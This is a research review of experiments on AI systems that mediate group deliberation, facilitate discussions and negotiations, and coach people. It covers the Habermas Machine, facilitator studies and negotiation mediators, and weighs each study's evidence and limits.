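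Another possibility is that participants followed the majority because they kept reading statements that favoured it. If so, groups that happened to see more of these statements should have shifted further, but the researchers found no such relationship. They conclude that the content of the statements, rather than repeated exposure, changed people's views. This is reassuring, but their measure captures only which side a statement leaned towards, so it would miss a statement that stood halfway between the sides and left out the minority's best argument.

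### A citizens' assembly without experts

Most participants came from an online research platform, so the researchers also tried the machine with a more representative group. The Sortition Foundation, which organises citizens' assemblies, recruited 200 people to match the UK population in age, gender, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and region. These participants met online for an hour a week over three weeks in April and May 2023. They endorsed the group statements about as strongly as the earlier participants had, and their agreement index also rose.

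All the groups in this assembly discussed the same nine questions, which made it possible to see whether separate groups moved in the same direction. On five questions there was some evidence that they did:

| Proposal | In favour before | In favour after | Evidence for a shift in ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% | Strong |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK | 39% | 51% | Strong |
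| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% | Weak |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% | Weak |
| Reach net-zero emissions | 75% | 80% | Weak |

Views on Brexit didn't change. Opposition to free childcare from birth grew from 33% to 41%, but the change in ratings was not statistically significant. The other two questions, on the retirement age and the value of the internet, showed no clear shift. According to The GovLab's *The Peacemaking Machine* (2025), an account of a public talk by two of the researchers, Tessler called the shifts small and said the machine had largely failed to affect entrenched issues.

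The analysis by topic was exploratory, and the three weak results need especially cautious reading. Nine independent tests at the usual 5% threshold have a 37% chance of producing at least one false positive if no opinions really moved. The results on prisons and asylum are much less likely to be flukes, since each would arise by chance less than 0.1% of the time.

Groups that never met could have moved the same way because the same arguments persuaded them, or because the LLM tilted all their statements in one direction. Four of the five shifts were towards positions usually associated with the left; the exception was national pride. Tessler and colleagues checked whether groups moved towards a proposal more often when the machine's statements leaned that way. They found no statistically significant relationship, which they take as evidence against bias in the LLM. This evidence is fairly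 weak, because the estimate pointed towards an influence and was too uncertain to rule one out.

The assembly also had no expert testimony or fact-finding phase, which are normally a large part of citizens' assemblies. Ireland's, for example, hears from a range of experts before its members deliberate. The shifts in this study therefore reflect what participants already knew and what others in their group wrote. Someone who moved towards a more open asylum policy after an hour might have moved further, or back again, after learning how the present system works.

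In 2026, Tessler and colleagues suggested filling this gap with balanced briefing material or an AI that answers factual questions. They also warned that such an assistant could introduce bias by leading people to a predetermined conclusion or silencing minority views.

### Has anyone repeated the experiment?

The assembly replicated the main results with a different sample, but the same team ran it. No independent team appears to have repeated the mediation experiment with new groups since.

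Later work has mostly reused the data or extended the idea. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) uses opinions and votes from the virtual assembly to check its results on algorithms that pick a representative set of opinions. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) tests a measure of ambiguity on four collections of text, one of which consists of eight sets of about 70 group statements from the machine. *Habermolt* adds AI representatives to the original design but doesn't test whether the original findings hold up.

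Other researchers could repeat the experiments. The questions and participants' feedback are public, and Tessler and colleagues note in their 2026 essay that a team could build a similar mediator from ordinary chatbots. A repeat would be especially useful outside the UK, with a live discussion as the comparison and something at stake. The original participants knew that no policy depended on their answers, which probably made it easier for them to be generous to the other side.

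### Is agreement the right goal?

Some critics accept the results but doubt that they matter much for democracy. The political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Rocío Titiunik made this kind of objection in *Public opinion alone won't save democracy* (2024), a commentary in the same issue of *Science* as the study. Ball's *Can science save democracy?* quotes them as saying that preventing democratic decline requires as much attention to political institutions, electoral rules and the behaviour of elites as to individuals. Their point is that a country whose citizens agree with each other could still lose its democracy if its leaders ignore the rules. This limits what we can expect an AI mediator to fix, but it gives no reason to think that the mediator fails to help people reach agreement.

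Others object to the task itself. Volpe, in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, thinks AI can benefit deliberation but questions what sort of agreement a consensus generator produces, and whether it leaves out some people's moral views. Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, gives the most detailed version of this objection. Like Volpe, he denies that Habermas made consensus the purpose of discussion, and he adds that whatever people decide should remain open to challenge. But the machine's procedure always ends with a winning statement, and it gives participants no way to conclude that their positions can't be reconciled.

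Habermas also rejected the machine's association with him. *Habermas distances himself from Google's "Habermas Machine"* (2025) relays a report in the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, a German newspaper, in which he argued that the researchers had misunderstood his theory and that his name was apparently being used for promotion. Google DeepMind replied that it did not intend to use his name for any future project.

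Tessler and colleagues had anticipated part of the objection in 2024. They wrote that a group statement doesn't have to express a single view. It can set out a range of opinions, and people may endorse it because they think it came from a fair process, even if they disagree with some of it. In their 2026 essay, they use "common ground" in a broad sense that also covers statements recording where a group remains divided. They describe the machine's output as a proposal that people can criticise, change or reject.

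This reply is a convincing account of what such a system could do, but the researchers trained the system they tested for a narrower aim, which was to maximise endorsement. It would spell out a disagreement only if it predicted that members would prefer that statement to one that left the disagreement out. The researchers also presented the rise in the agreement index as a success, although people can find common ground in the 2026 essay's sense while remaining just as divided.

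Parts of the criticism go too far, however. Palomo Hernández argues that the machine takes people's preferences as given, when deliberation should help to form them. But some participants changed their positions after reading a text that contained other people's reasons. He also criticises the utilitarian averaging of the 2022 prototype, which the Habermas Machine has replaced with elections based on rankings. Participants could also reject the winning statement, since the rating scale ran down to "strongly disagree".

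Palomo Hernández's complaint about the agenda applies more to the experiments than to the tool. An LLM generated the questions and the researchers filtered them, so participants had no say in what they discussed. He accepts that a group could use the same machine on questions it chose itself. In *Why AI Technosolutionism Harms Democracy and Deliberation* (2025), he and Oleart argue more broadly against treating democratic problems as technical ones. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* describes them as fearing that optimised text will replace political action.

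### Can people deliberate without meeting?

Henrik Skaug Sætra, who studies the ethics of technology, criticizes the isolation of the participants. In *Computation and Deliberation*, published on BLOG@CACM, he imagines people in separate pods making policy by interacting only with the machine, and says this is not deliberation. He argues that friction between people is useful because disagreement and emotion help them understand what others value. The study measured endorsement and agreement but not whether participants came to trust or respect each other. Without such measures, he says, it is hard to tell whether the machine resolved anything or created an "illusion of consensus".

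Surveys from the experiments help with a few of these concerns. The 2026 essay reports that participants usually felt they had influenced the outcome, often said they had learned about other viewpoints, and almost never felt unwanted pressure to adopt a position. This makes it less likely that people approved the statements because they felt pushed. But people can learn what their opponents think without trusting them, and the surveys included no task that would reveal trust.

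Sætra also worries that the machine's apparent neutrality may make people less critical of its statements. In the standard procedure, participants knew that an algorithm had produced the group statements. Researchers could test his concern by showing two sets of groups identical statements, telling one set that an AI wrote them and the other that a person did. If the first set rated the statements higher, part of the machine's appeal would come from the belief that an AI wrote them.

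When a political philosopher asked at the 2025 talk whether the system supports deliberation in Habermas's sense, Tessler conceded that the approach was "minimally deliberative", according to The GovLab. The 2026 essay adds that trust and empathy, which private mediation does little to build, may matter more for resolving a conflict than for agreeing the text of a document. A university committee that needs wording for a policy may therefore lose little by working through private submissions, whereas neighbours who must go on living next to each other could lose quite a lot. At the talk, Tessler suggested combining AI mediation with parts of ordinary discussion, so that people would get help with the wording and still speak to each other.

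## Does a live AI facilitator bring a group closer to a joint decision?

In the Habermas Machine experiments, people never spoke to each other. In other studies, people talked with help from an AI, either during the conversation or just before it. The AI often changed how people talked, and they usually liked it, but it seldom changed how much they agreed or how well they decided. The main exception is a November 2026 experiment, in which groups with an AI facilitator were much more likely to agree unanimously on the right answer.

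### An early attempt: help with wording

Argyle and colleagues ran one of the first large experiments of this kind in October 2022. They paired each of 1,574 Americans with someone who disagreed with them about gun laws. In some pairs, GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, offered one partner three rewordings of a message before they sent it. One restated the other person's point to show understanding, one acknowledged that the other person's view was legitimate, and one was simply more polite. The writer could send any of these, edit it or keep the original, and accepted a suggestion about two-thirds of the time.

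People whose partner had this help rated the conversation about four percentage points higher than people in ordinary chats did. They were also about 2.5 points more willing to respect political opponents and hear them out. The second effect grew to about six points in chats long enough for all four planned suggestions, but only 44% of participants had chats that long. Nearly three months later, the researchers found no sign that either effect had lasted.

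Argyle and colleagues weren't trying to produce agreement, and they took the lack of extra change in people's views on gun policy as a reassuring sign that the AI didn't manipulate anyone. A writing assistant with other instructions could have quite different effects. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (2025) reports a later experiment with group conversations. In one condition, the researchers instructed GPT-4o to express the user's opinion strongly, even if this was divisive, and not to seek compromise.

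### Dividing money among charities

Parisi and colleagues did aim for agreement. Each of their groups of three went through three rounds, with three different charities in each. In each round, members privately decided how to divide money among the charities, chatted for five minutes, and then divided it again, still individually. The researchers measured how much closer together the members' answers were after the chat.

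For this they used Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic that normally serves to check whether several raters judge things alike. It compares how much the members differ on each charity with how much all nine of the group's figures differ from one another:

α = 1 − (average squared difference between members' figures for the same charity) / (average squared difference between any two of the nine figures)

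Parisi and colleagues converted α to a score from 0 to 100 with the formula (300α + 100) / 4, so identical splits score 100. Suppose three members start with splits of 60/20/20, 40/40/20 and 20/40/40. Their α is −0.11, which gives a score of 17. If they end with 50/30/20, 40/40/20 and 40/30/30, α is 0.67 and the score is 75.

The formula scores groups too low when their members want a nearly even split. Splits of 34/33/33, 33/34/33 and 33/33/34 are practically the same, but they score 0 because all nine figures are so similar that a one-point difference between members counts as large. But the researchers also measured the distance between members' splits directly, and the types of facilitation ranked in the same order.

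The first study, with 204 people in 68 groups, compared Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 4.5 Haiku and GPT-5 mini. All three had the same short prompt, which told them to help the group agree on an exact split. The study found no significant difference between the models in how much agreement rose. This is only weak evidence that they are equally good, because the researchers' own formula called for 86 groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d = 0.35. The study also had no rounds without AI for comparison.

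The second study, with 675 people in 225 groups, did include rounds without an AI facilitator. In the other two rounds, Gemini 2.5 Flash followed one of two strategies. As a summariser, it recapped what members had said and where they agreed. Under the "principles" strategy, it was supposed to speak only when it detected one of six problems, such as a member being left out or a group agreeing without giving reasons.

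| Average per round | No facilitator | Summariser | Principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus score before the chat | 51.8 | 50.4 | 51.1 |
| Consensus score after the chat | 80.7 | 82.2 | 77.5 |
| Gain | 28.9 | 31.8 | 26.4 |
| Messages from the three members | 15.0 | 14.0 | 14.0 |
| Inequality (variance in messages per member) | 2.22 | 2.39 | 2.14 |
| "I felt heard and understood" (1 to 5) | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.4 |

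Neither strategy significantly increased the gain, although the study could have missed a small benefit. Groups with the principles version gained slightly less than groups on their own.

Without a facilitator, the median group scored 100 after its chat, so at least half of the groups ended with practically identical splits and there was little for a facilitator to improve. The payout rule also favoured groups that agreed, which gave people a reason to compromise with or without help. The principles version may even have slowed agreement. The problem it detected most often, 636 times, was that people were agreeing too quickly or without reasons, and it usually responded by checking whether they really agreed. This may improve the discussion without raising the consensus score.

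### Why did people prefer it anyway?

Participants in the second study compared their three rounds at the end and favoured the ones with AI significantly more than chance would predict. Those who liked the summariser mostly praised the structure it gave the discussion, while those who liked the principles version said its questions made them think. Both groups also often mentioned inclusion, saying for example that the AI "made sure everyone was heard".

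But the chats were no more equal with a facilitator than without one. The principles version detected uneven participation 277 times, yet the inequality in the number of messages barely changed. Parisi and colleagues call this an "illusion of inclusion". A quiet member might still feel included when a summary mentions their only comment, which message counts wouldn't capture. But in ratings given right after each round, people felt just as heard without the AI, although scores of 4.5 out of 5 left little room for improvement.

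The facilitators also took up a lot of the conversation. In the first study, GPT-5 mini wrote an average of 579 words in a five-minute chat, while the three people together wrote about 100. Gemini wrote almost as much. Claude 4.5 Haiku wrote less than half as much as GPT-5 mini and left people more room to talk, but participants liked it least. A company that chose its facilitator by user ratings would therefore have picked one of the two that wrote the most, even though there was no evidence that they helped groups agree.

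### The facilitators changed who got the money

The AI steered some groups' decisions, although nobody intended it to and the consensus score did not reflect the change. In the second study, the Global Fund for Women received 5.5 percentage points less of the money in rounds with the principles version than in rounds without AI, and 3.8 points less with the summariser. The larger drop is about a sixth of the one-third share each charity would get in an even split.

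Parisi and colleagues hadn't planned this analysis and call it exploratory. With nine charities and two strategies, some differences would arise by chance. But both shifts had p-values below 0.001, low enough to remain significant after correcting for 18 comparisons, and both strategies moved the charity's share in the same direction.

The researchers suspect the cause is repetition. The AI often restated the splits that members suggested, which could make an unusual proposal seem more established than it was. In one chat from the first study, a group was discussing two animal charities and one that houses orphans. One member had given the orphans 20%, and another had given them nothing but was happy to change this. Gemini restated the split that gave the orphans nothing and asked the members one by one whether they were comfortable with it. It also asked whether anyone wanted to argue for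 a small share for the orphans, but nobody did, and all three members accepted the split within 90 seconds of its first being suggested. They all already preferred the animals, so they might have done the same without the AI. Researchers could test the explanation by comparing facilitators that repeat members' numbers with ones that summarise only their reasons.

### Can a facilitator help people combine what they know?

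Agreement was easy in the charity task because members had the same information and there was no right answer to find. Facilitators might be more useful when each member knows something that the others don't. Psychologists study this situation with "hidden profile" tasks, in which the best option looks second-best to everyone until they share what they know.

Suppose three neighbours are choosing between two traffic plans. Plan A has three advantages, but each neighbour has heard of only one, and each has heard of a different one. Plan B has two advantages, and all three neighbours know both. Each neighbour counts two points for B and one for A, so everyone arrives preferring B. If they share everything, A wins three to two. But if they mostly discuss what they all already know, as groups tend to, they will agree on B and feel confident about it.

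Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, gave a task like this to 1,475 people in 281 groups. Five members had ten minutes to choose one of three fictional cities to host a sporting event. There were ten facts about each city. The cities scored 6, 2 and 0, counting one point for each good fact and minus one for each bad fact. But the researchers distributed the facts so that each member's own information favoured the second-best city.

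Some groups had no help, and some saw one message at the start encouraging everyone to share what they knew. Others had a facilitator, either GPT-4o or a sixth participant with no special training. Neither knew any of the facts. Their job was to get everyone to contribute and to keep track of the pros and cons.

Groups facilitated by GPT-4o mentioned 2.9 more facts on average than groups without a facilitator (d = 0.61), and also significantly more than groups with a human facilitator. Every member contributed at least one new fact in 61% of the GPT-4o groups, compared with 39% of the groups without a facilitator. GPT-4o seems to have got people to share more largely by addressing them by name, which it did in 68% of its messages, compared with 25% for the human facilitators. Some participants appreciated this, but others felt singled out.

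The decisions didn't improve. The best city won in 31% of groups without help, 21% of those that saw the message, 30% of those with a human facilitator and 23% of those with GPT-4o. Differences of this size could easily be due to chance. With about 70 groups of each kind, the true effect of GPT-4o could plausibly range from a fall of 23 percentage points to a rise of 6, so the experiment rules out a large benefit but not a small one.

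Alsobay and colleagues also worked out what each group would have chosen if it had added up the good and bad facts its members mentioned. The best city would have won in 63% of the GPT-4o groups, nearly three times the share that actually chose it, and in 60% of the groups without help. Most groups had therefore heard enough to make the right choice, but many still chose the city that had looked best at the start. Facts about that city were also more strongly linked to groups' choices than facts about the best one. A facilitator that only draws out information can't do much to change how groups weigh it.

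About 90% of the groups reached a unanimous decision, but most of those chose a worse city. By the consensus measures used in other studies, these discussions would rank among the most successful in the field.

### A facilitator that did improve decisions

*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) reports a much better result from a different hidden profile task, in which 138 groups of three chose between candidates for an academic job. Each time someone posted a message, GPT-5 rated three possible responses for helpfulness from 0 to 100: summarising the discussion, encouraging a quiet member, or playing devil's advocate by raising an alternative when the group seemed to be agreeing too soon. It sent the highest-rated one only if the score was above 70. In some groups everyone saw the same facilitator messages, and in others each member had a private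 facilitator.

All three members chose the right candidate in 26 of 46 groups with a shared AI facilitator (56.5%) and in 26 of 46 with private facilitators, compared with 15 of 46 groups without AI (32.6%). The AI wasn't told which candidate was right. The odds of a unanimous vote were more than four times as high in groups with AI as in groups without it.

Alsobay and colleagues had started from almost the same success rate without AI, but the two experiments differed in many other ways:

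| | City task | Hiring task |
|---|---|---|
| Group size | 5 | 3 |
| First impressions | Everyone's facts favour the same wrong city | Each member's facts favour a different candidate |
| How to judge the options | Weigh good and bad facts | Count "exceptional" ratings |
| Reward for a right answer | None | Bonus if all three are right |
| Facilitator | GPT-4o, every 90 seconds | GPT-5, only when it expects to help |
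| What counts as right | A majority reports the best city | All three choose the best candidate |
| Right without AI | 31% | 33% |
| Right with AI | 23% | 57% |

Córdova and colleagues suggest that their facilitator worked because it had a different response for each of three known problems and chose when to use each one. This is plausible, especially because GPT-4o had nothing like a devil's advocate role. But the hiring task was also easier in one respect. Each of the three members had information pointing to a different one of the three candidates, so one member presumably favoured the right candidate from the start. The group had to recognise that this member was right, whereas in the city task everyone had to give up their first choice. Córdova and colleagues acknowledge that a shared bias towards one wrong option would have made their task harder.

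Some of the improvement may also reflect more agreement rather than better judgement. A group in which two members were right and one was wrong counted as a failure, so a facilitator that only persuaded the last member to join the others would have raised the success rate. Consistent with this, groups with either kind of facilitator sent nearly 60% more messages agreeing on a choice than groups without AI. Groups with a shared facilitator also revealed more private information about the right candidate, an average of 2.3 pieces compared with 1.7 without AI. Groups with private facilitators revealed 1.9 pieces, not significantly more than groups without AI, but did as well as groups with a shared facilitator.

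For a hiring committee that must reach a unanimous decision, this kind of help is still valuable. It's less clear how far the result will generalise. The numbers are fairly small, and the researchers had to exclude 48 other groups, mostly because a member never voted. They also point out that many real decisions have no correct answer, and that they didn't test trained human facilitators. Repeating the city task with the new facilitator would show whether it can also help groups whose members all start out wrong.

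### Does it help to prepare people first?

Li and colleagues tested a chatbot that participants used before discussing a policy. It asked them what they really knew about the policy and how an opponent might reason. The chatbot had instructions not to take sides or try to make anyone's views less extreme. The participants then discussed the policy for ten minutes without AI. The topics were work requirements for Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes), live facial recognition by the police, and federal funding for public broadcasters.

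The discussion scores covered seven aspects of each message, including how well the writer justified a position, how they treated counterarguments and whether they tried to build consensus. The chatbot groups scored higher than both the groups that had watched a video (d = 0.31) and those that had reflected in writing without AI (d = 0.27). Unaided reflection produced no detectable improvement over the video, and it left people with slightly more extreme views just before the discussion. Reflection apparently improved the discussion only when something responded to people's answers.

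The LLM that scored the discussions, Google's Gemma 4, had also talked to participants beforehand, so it might have given higher scores to people who had picked up some of its ways of arguing. When human raters scored 108 of the messages, their total scores correlated reasonably well with Gemma's (0.70), but their scores for respect towards the groups that a policy affects barely correlated with Gemma's (0.05).

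The improvement occurred mainly in groups whose members started on opposite sides, where the effect compared with the video was d = 0.38. The effect was close to zero in groups without opposing views, but there were only 88 of these groups, too few to rule out a moderate effect. Discussion made their members' views more extreme, and the chatbot didn't clearly prevent this.

Li and colleagues measured agreement, but only as a secondary outcome. The gap between a group's most extreme members shrank most in groups that used the chatbot, but they don't report whether the difference between conditions was significant, so the evidence that the chatbot increased convergence is only suggestive. Individual opinions moved by almost the same total amount in all three conditions, between 0.73 and 0.79 points on a seven-point scale. With the chatbot, more of that movement came before the discussion. While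 reflecting, 30% of chatbot users changed their rating, compared with 17% of those who watched the video.

### Why did written statements seem to work better?

The Habermas Machine raised its group agreement index by about eight points, while Parisi and colleagues found no significant gain from live facilitation in their charity study. The two teams measured agreement differently and, more importantly, used different kinds of comparison groups. The Habermas Machine was compared with groups that never talked, whereas the comparison groups in the charity study did talk, and their consensus score rose by 29 points without any AI. The live facilitator therefore had to improve on discussion that was already raising consensus.

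Its participants also started with more disagreement, because they discussed contentious political questions instead of choosing between worthy charities. Parisi and colleagues expect that facilitators might help more when people have real conflicts of interest or different information. The hiring experiment supports this, but the city experiment doesn't.

Time limits probably matter less than they seem to. Five minutes is short compared with the Habermas Machine's procedure, which takes about 15 minutes per question. But decisions improved in the hiring task, where groups had to talk for only five minutes, and not in the city task, where groups had ten.

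The age of the models doesn't explain the contrast either, since the Habermas Machine used a language model from 2022, older than the models behind any of the live facilitators that failed to help. Model age could still explain some of the differences among the live experiments. Parisi and colleagues used small, fast models with extended reasoning switched off so they could reply in time, and Alsobay and colleagues used GPT-4o. The one clearly successful experiment used GPT-5. All of these models are old by now, and newer ones may be better at judging when to speak.

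A live facilitator also has a harder job than a system that collects opinions in private, because it has to respond within seconds and members have to divide their attention between its messages and each other's. By contrast, the Habermas Machine can discard dozens of drafts before anyone reads one, and Li and colleagues' chatbot had finished before the conversation began. Participants in the city task rated GPT-4o as better than the human facilitators at drawing out and summarising information, but also as more distracting. Sending messages privately during the discussion isn't an obvious solution, since people in the hiring experiment preferred the facilitator that everyone could see.

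Researchers could combine the two approaches by letting people talk while an AI drafts a statement for them to accept or reject. *From Divergence to Consensus* (Triantafyllopoulos and Kalles, 2025) describes a chat system that does this. When someone rejects a proposal, the LLM asks why, then tries one of five strategies, such as clearing up a misunderstanding or suggesting a compromise. But the pilot compared three LLMs only with one another, and its main measure was how closely the wording of the final proposal resembled members' opening positions. A proposal can score well on that measure by repeating what everyone said at the start, even if nobody has changed position.

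## Does AI help opposing parties strike a deal?

Most of the groups in the facilitation experiments had little to lose by agreeing. Agreement is harder for a buyer who wants a refund and a seller who doesn't want to give one, because at least part of what one side gains, the other loses. In negotiations like this, AI has so far been better at proposing good deals than at getting people to accept them.

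### A quarrel over a basketball jersey

Hale and Gratch asked 164 Americans to play the seller in an online dispute. The buyer has ordered a basketball jersey for a sick nephew and believes the wrong one arrived. The seller refuses a refund, saying the buyer misread the listing, and each has posted a bad review of the other. GPT-4o played the buyer every time, which the sellers learned only after the experiment was over.

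The two sides took turns sending messages. After eight messages, either could propose a final deal or walk away. Some disputes had no mediator, some had an untrained crowd worker, and some had an AI mediator that combined two models. After each message, GPT-5 mini rated how much the dispute needed help on a scale from 1 to 10, and a score above 7 prompted the larger GPT-5 to write something. Both human and AI mediators could see how many points each side had assigned to each issue.

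| Mediator | Settled | Walked away | Impasse rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 29 | 26 | 47.3% |
| None | 27 | 32 | 54.2% |
| Untrained human | 21 | 29 | 58.0% |

Differences of this size could easily be due to chance (p = 0.53). Compared with having no mediator, the AI's true effect could plausibly be anything from 25 percentage points fewer impasses to 11 points more. If an AI mediator prevents seven impasses in every hundred disputes, an experiment would need about 800 disputes in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. This experiment had 50 to 59 per group, so it provides very little evidence on whether AI mediators help parties settle.

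The disputes were also unusually hard to settle. When Hale and other colleagues first used the jersey scenario, about one in five disputes ended in an impasse, compared with more than half in this study. Hale and Gratch chose an AI buyer because many human buyers don't get angry, which leaves a mediator little to do. They acknowledge that the results may not apply to disputes between two people.

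The AI did calm the sellers down. Their average combined score for anger, fear and sadness, on the LLM-graded scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.24 just before a message from the AI mediator to 0.18 just after. Messages from human mediators made no significant difference. Because people often cool off after an outburst anyway, Hale and Gratch had GPT-5 mini mark the points in the unmediated disputes where it would have stepped in. Negative emotion didn't fall significantly at those points, which suggests that the AI's messages caused the drop. The combined score is a rough measure, though, because the LLM's grades for fear and sadness barely matched human ones.

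The AI and human mediators stepped in about equally often, 7.1 and 6.2 times per dispute, but the AI suggested a trade-off at 38% of its opportunities to speak, compared with 7% for the humans. In one message, the AI suggested that the buyer either return the jersey for a full refund and pay the postage, or keep it for a partial refund, with both sides updating their reviews. In a typical message, a human mediator said only that both sides would have to compromise. The human mediators' instructions covered when to step in but not how to put together a trade-off, which may explain part of the gap.

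### Was there a better deal to find?

A trade-off helps only if the two sides care about different things. A seller who worries mainly about reputation can refund a buyer who cares mainly about money, in return for the buyer removing a bad review. If both care only about the money, they have nothing to trade. Negotiation researchers call the scope for such trades integrative potential.

Hale and Gratch calculate it by comparing how the buyer and the seller spread their 100 points over the four issues:

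integrative potential = 1 − (b · s) / (|b| × |s|)

b · s is the buyer's points multiplied by the seller's points on each issue, added up across all issues. |b| and |s| are the lengths of the two lists, each calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared points. The formula gives 0 if both sides spread their points identically and 1 if they put them on entirely different issues.

For the AI buyer and a seller with the average preferences, b · s is (57 × 39) + (14 × 30) + (16 × 16) + (13 × 15) = 3,094. The lengths are about 62.2 and 53.9, so integrative potential is 1 − 3,094 / 3,353 = 0.08, which is very low because both care most about the refund. If the seller instead put 70 points on getting the buyer's review removed and 10 on each other issue, integrative potential would rise to 0.59. If this seller gave a full refund and both reviews came down, the buyer would get 73 points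 and the seller 70, for a joint value of 143. With the average seller, the same deal has a joint value of 103.

The AI's suggestion of a partial refund shows why joint value isn't the only thing that matters in a deal. Suppose both reviews come down and nobody apologises. Half a refund counts for half the points:

- Buyer: 28.5 for the partial refund + 16 for the seller's review = 44.5
- Average seller: 19.5 for the money kept + 30 for the buyer's review = 49.5

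The partial refund has a joint value of 94, nine points less than the full refund, because the buyer cares more about the money than the seller does. But it divides the value almost evenly, whereas the full refund gives the buyer 73 and the seller 30. A mediator that considered only joint value would recommend the full refund, despite its less even split.

The AI mediator's advantage over the human ones grew as integrative potential rose, but for joint value the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.056). The pattern was significant for the sellers' points (p = 0.04) but not for the buyers' (p = 0.16). This analysis left out the disputes without a mediator, so it can't show that an AI mediator is better than none. The points were also a somewhat unreliable measure, because when sellers restated their priorities after the dispute, the new ranking correlated only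 moderately with the old one (0.58).

Some researchers replace both parties with LLMs, which makes experiments much cheaper. *PROMEDIATE* (Liu, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues, 2025) did this with six cases from Harvard's negotiation training materials. In the hardest version, an AI mediator designed to notice emotional and communication problems raised an LLM-graded consensus score by 10.7 percentage points, compared with 7.0 for a generic one. Such simulations can help developers choose between designs, but they can't show whether a real, angry customer would accept the deal.

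### Can AI prepare people to negotiate?

The mediators in the jersey dispute could look up what each side wanted. Real mediators have to find out, and many do so through pre-mediation, in which they talk to each side alone before the joint session. But mediators often skip this step. *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (Bergen and Kraus, 2026) cites a survey of more than 1,000 mediators in which 34% went without any substantive preparation in civil cases and 61% in family cases.

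Bergen and Kraus built an AI to do these interviews. One copy of GPT-4o talks to the person, a second estimates what they want and how they feel, a third checks each reply before it goes out, and a fourth writes a report for the human mediator. In their first study, 38 students prepared for a dispute with two imaginary roommates over chores, quiet hours and guests. Twenty talked to the AI for eight to ten minutes, and the other 18 talked to a professional mediator.

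Students' trust in their mediator and their confidence in a good outcome for everyone rose by similar amounts in both groups. The AI also estimated the students' preferences more accurately, with a typical error of 0.61 compared with 0.95 for the professionals. But it was too quick to affirm what students said, doing so in 36.6% of its messages, about twice the professionals' rate of 18.9%. Students who had talked to the AI then rated the disputed issues as slightly more important than before (+0.20 on a five-point scale), while those who had talked to a professional rated them as less important (−0.36). Negotiators who come to care more about an issue such as the guest policy will be less willing to trade it away.

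Bergen and Kraus then told the AI to challenge vague answers, ask how the roommates might see things and test whether the student's hopes were realistic. With 22 new students, the share of affirming messages fell to 16.8%. Confidence in negotiating rose significantly, but trust in the mediator no longer did. The results for this version don't include the importance ratings, so it isn't clear that less praise made anyone more flexible. The samples in both studies were tiny, and none of the students went on to negotiate, so we can't tell from either study whether the interviews lead to better deals.

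A larger experiment compared an AI coach with a written guide. Duddu, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI Coaching Prepare us for Workplace Negotiations?*, had 267 people prepare to ask their boss for a raise, a promotion or time off. Half used Trucey, a coach that gave advice drawn from negotiation research and then played the boss in a rehearsal. The others used either ordinary ChatGPT or a handbook with the same research-based advice. Participants rated themselves before and after:

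| Average change | Trucey | ChatGPT | Handbook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of negotiating | −0.19 | +0.14 | −0.10 |
| Sense of empowerment | +0.04 | +0.04 | +0.26 |
| Willingness to start a negotiation | +0.26 | +0.36 | +0.31 |

The handbook did significantly better than Trucey on empowerment (d = 0.40), and people found it easier to use. Trucey reduced fear the most, though its advantage was small over ChatGPT and even smaller over the handbook. Willingness to negotiate rose by about the same amount whichever tool people used. In separate interviews with 15 people, participants liked rehearsing with the AI but said its advice was wordy and fragmented, whereas they could look through the whole handbook at their own pace. Like the study of the roommate dispute, this one ended before anyone negotiated.

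The averages may hide differences between people. *Not My Truce* (Duddu, Parekh and colleagues, 2026) sorted the same participants into three personality types. Outgoing, emotionally stable people gained most from the handbook. More reserved people, who were also less open to new experiences, gained more confidence in their abilities from Trucey than from ChatGPT. Anxious, less agreeable people gained little from any of these tools. The handbook had only 67 readers, about 22 per type on average, so these patterns should be tested on a new sample before anyone designs a coach around them.

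Coaching one side could make agreement harder. In Law360's *How AI Became The 'Backseat Driver' In Settlement Talks*, lawyers complain that AI gets in the way of settling because clients who consult it arrive with unrealistic expectations, bring up inaccurate or irrelevant case law and second-guess their own counsel. These are impressions, and lawyers have an interest in clients not checking their advice elsewhere. But the complaint is consistent with what Bergen and Kraus found with the overly agreeable version of their interviewer.

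An AI that reads both sides' documents may give a more realistic answer. Wolters Kluwer's *AI can now resolve commercial disputes. Is the world ready?* describes a test in which a model read the documents from 12 past disputes and, in every case, suggested a figure within 10% of the actual settlement. The test used carefully refined prompts, apparently developed on the same disputes, so the model might do worse on new ones. Predicting the settlement two parties reached after months of negotiation is also easier than persuading them to accept it on the first day.

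### Should the AI advise, coach or decide?

Parties to a dispute can refuse anything a mediator suggests. Zhu and colleagues studied people who could instead let an AI make some of their moves. They had 243 people play a trading game in groups of three. Each player starts with coloured chips and privately knows how much each colour is worth to them. On each of nine turns, one player offers a trade, and the other two privately accept or decline it. If both accept, the software picks one at random to make the trade. Players earn a bonus based on how much their chips gain in value.

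Suppose Ann values a red chip at 2 points and a green one at 6, while Ben values red at 6 and green at 2. Ann could offer three red chips for three green ones:

- Ann: 18 − 6 = 12 points gained
- Ben: 18 − 6 = 12 points gained

Or she could offer seven red for three green:

- Ann: 18 − 14 = 4 points gained
- Ben: 42 − 6 = 36 points gained

The larger trade creates 40 points of joint value and the equal swap only 24, because more chips go to the person who values them more. But Ann doesn't know Ben's values, and seven for three looks like a bad bargain. In an earlier study of the same game, groups without AI favoured small, even swaps and captured only 54% of the available value.

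Each group played three games, with a different AI tool in each. All three tools ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, which captured 60% of the available value in simulations where it played every seat. Players chose on every turn whether to use the tool and could not see whether their opponents had used it.

When asked which tool they would want in future, 44% of players chose the adviser, 19% the delegate and 15% the coach, while 21% wanted none. Players who chose the adviser often liked keeping control. One wrote that it helped when the strategy became unclear and that they "still have full control."

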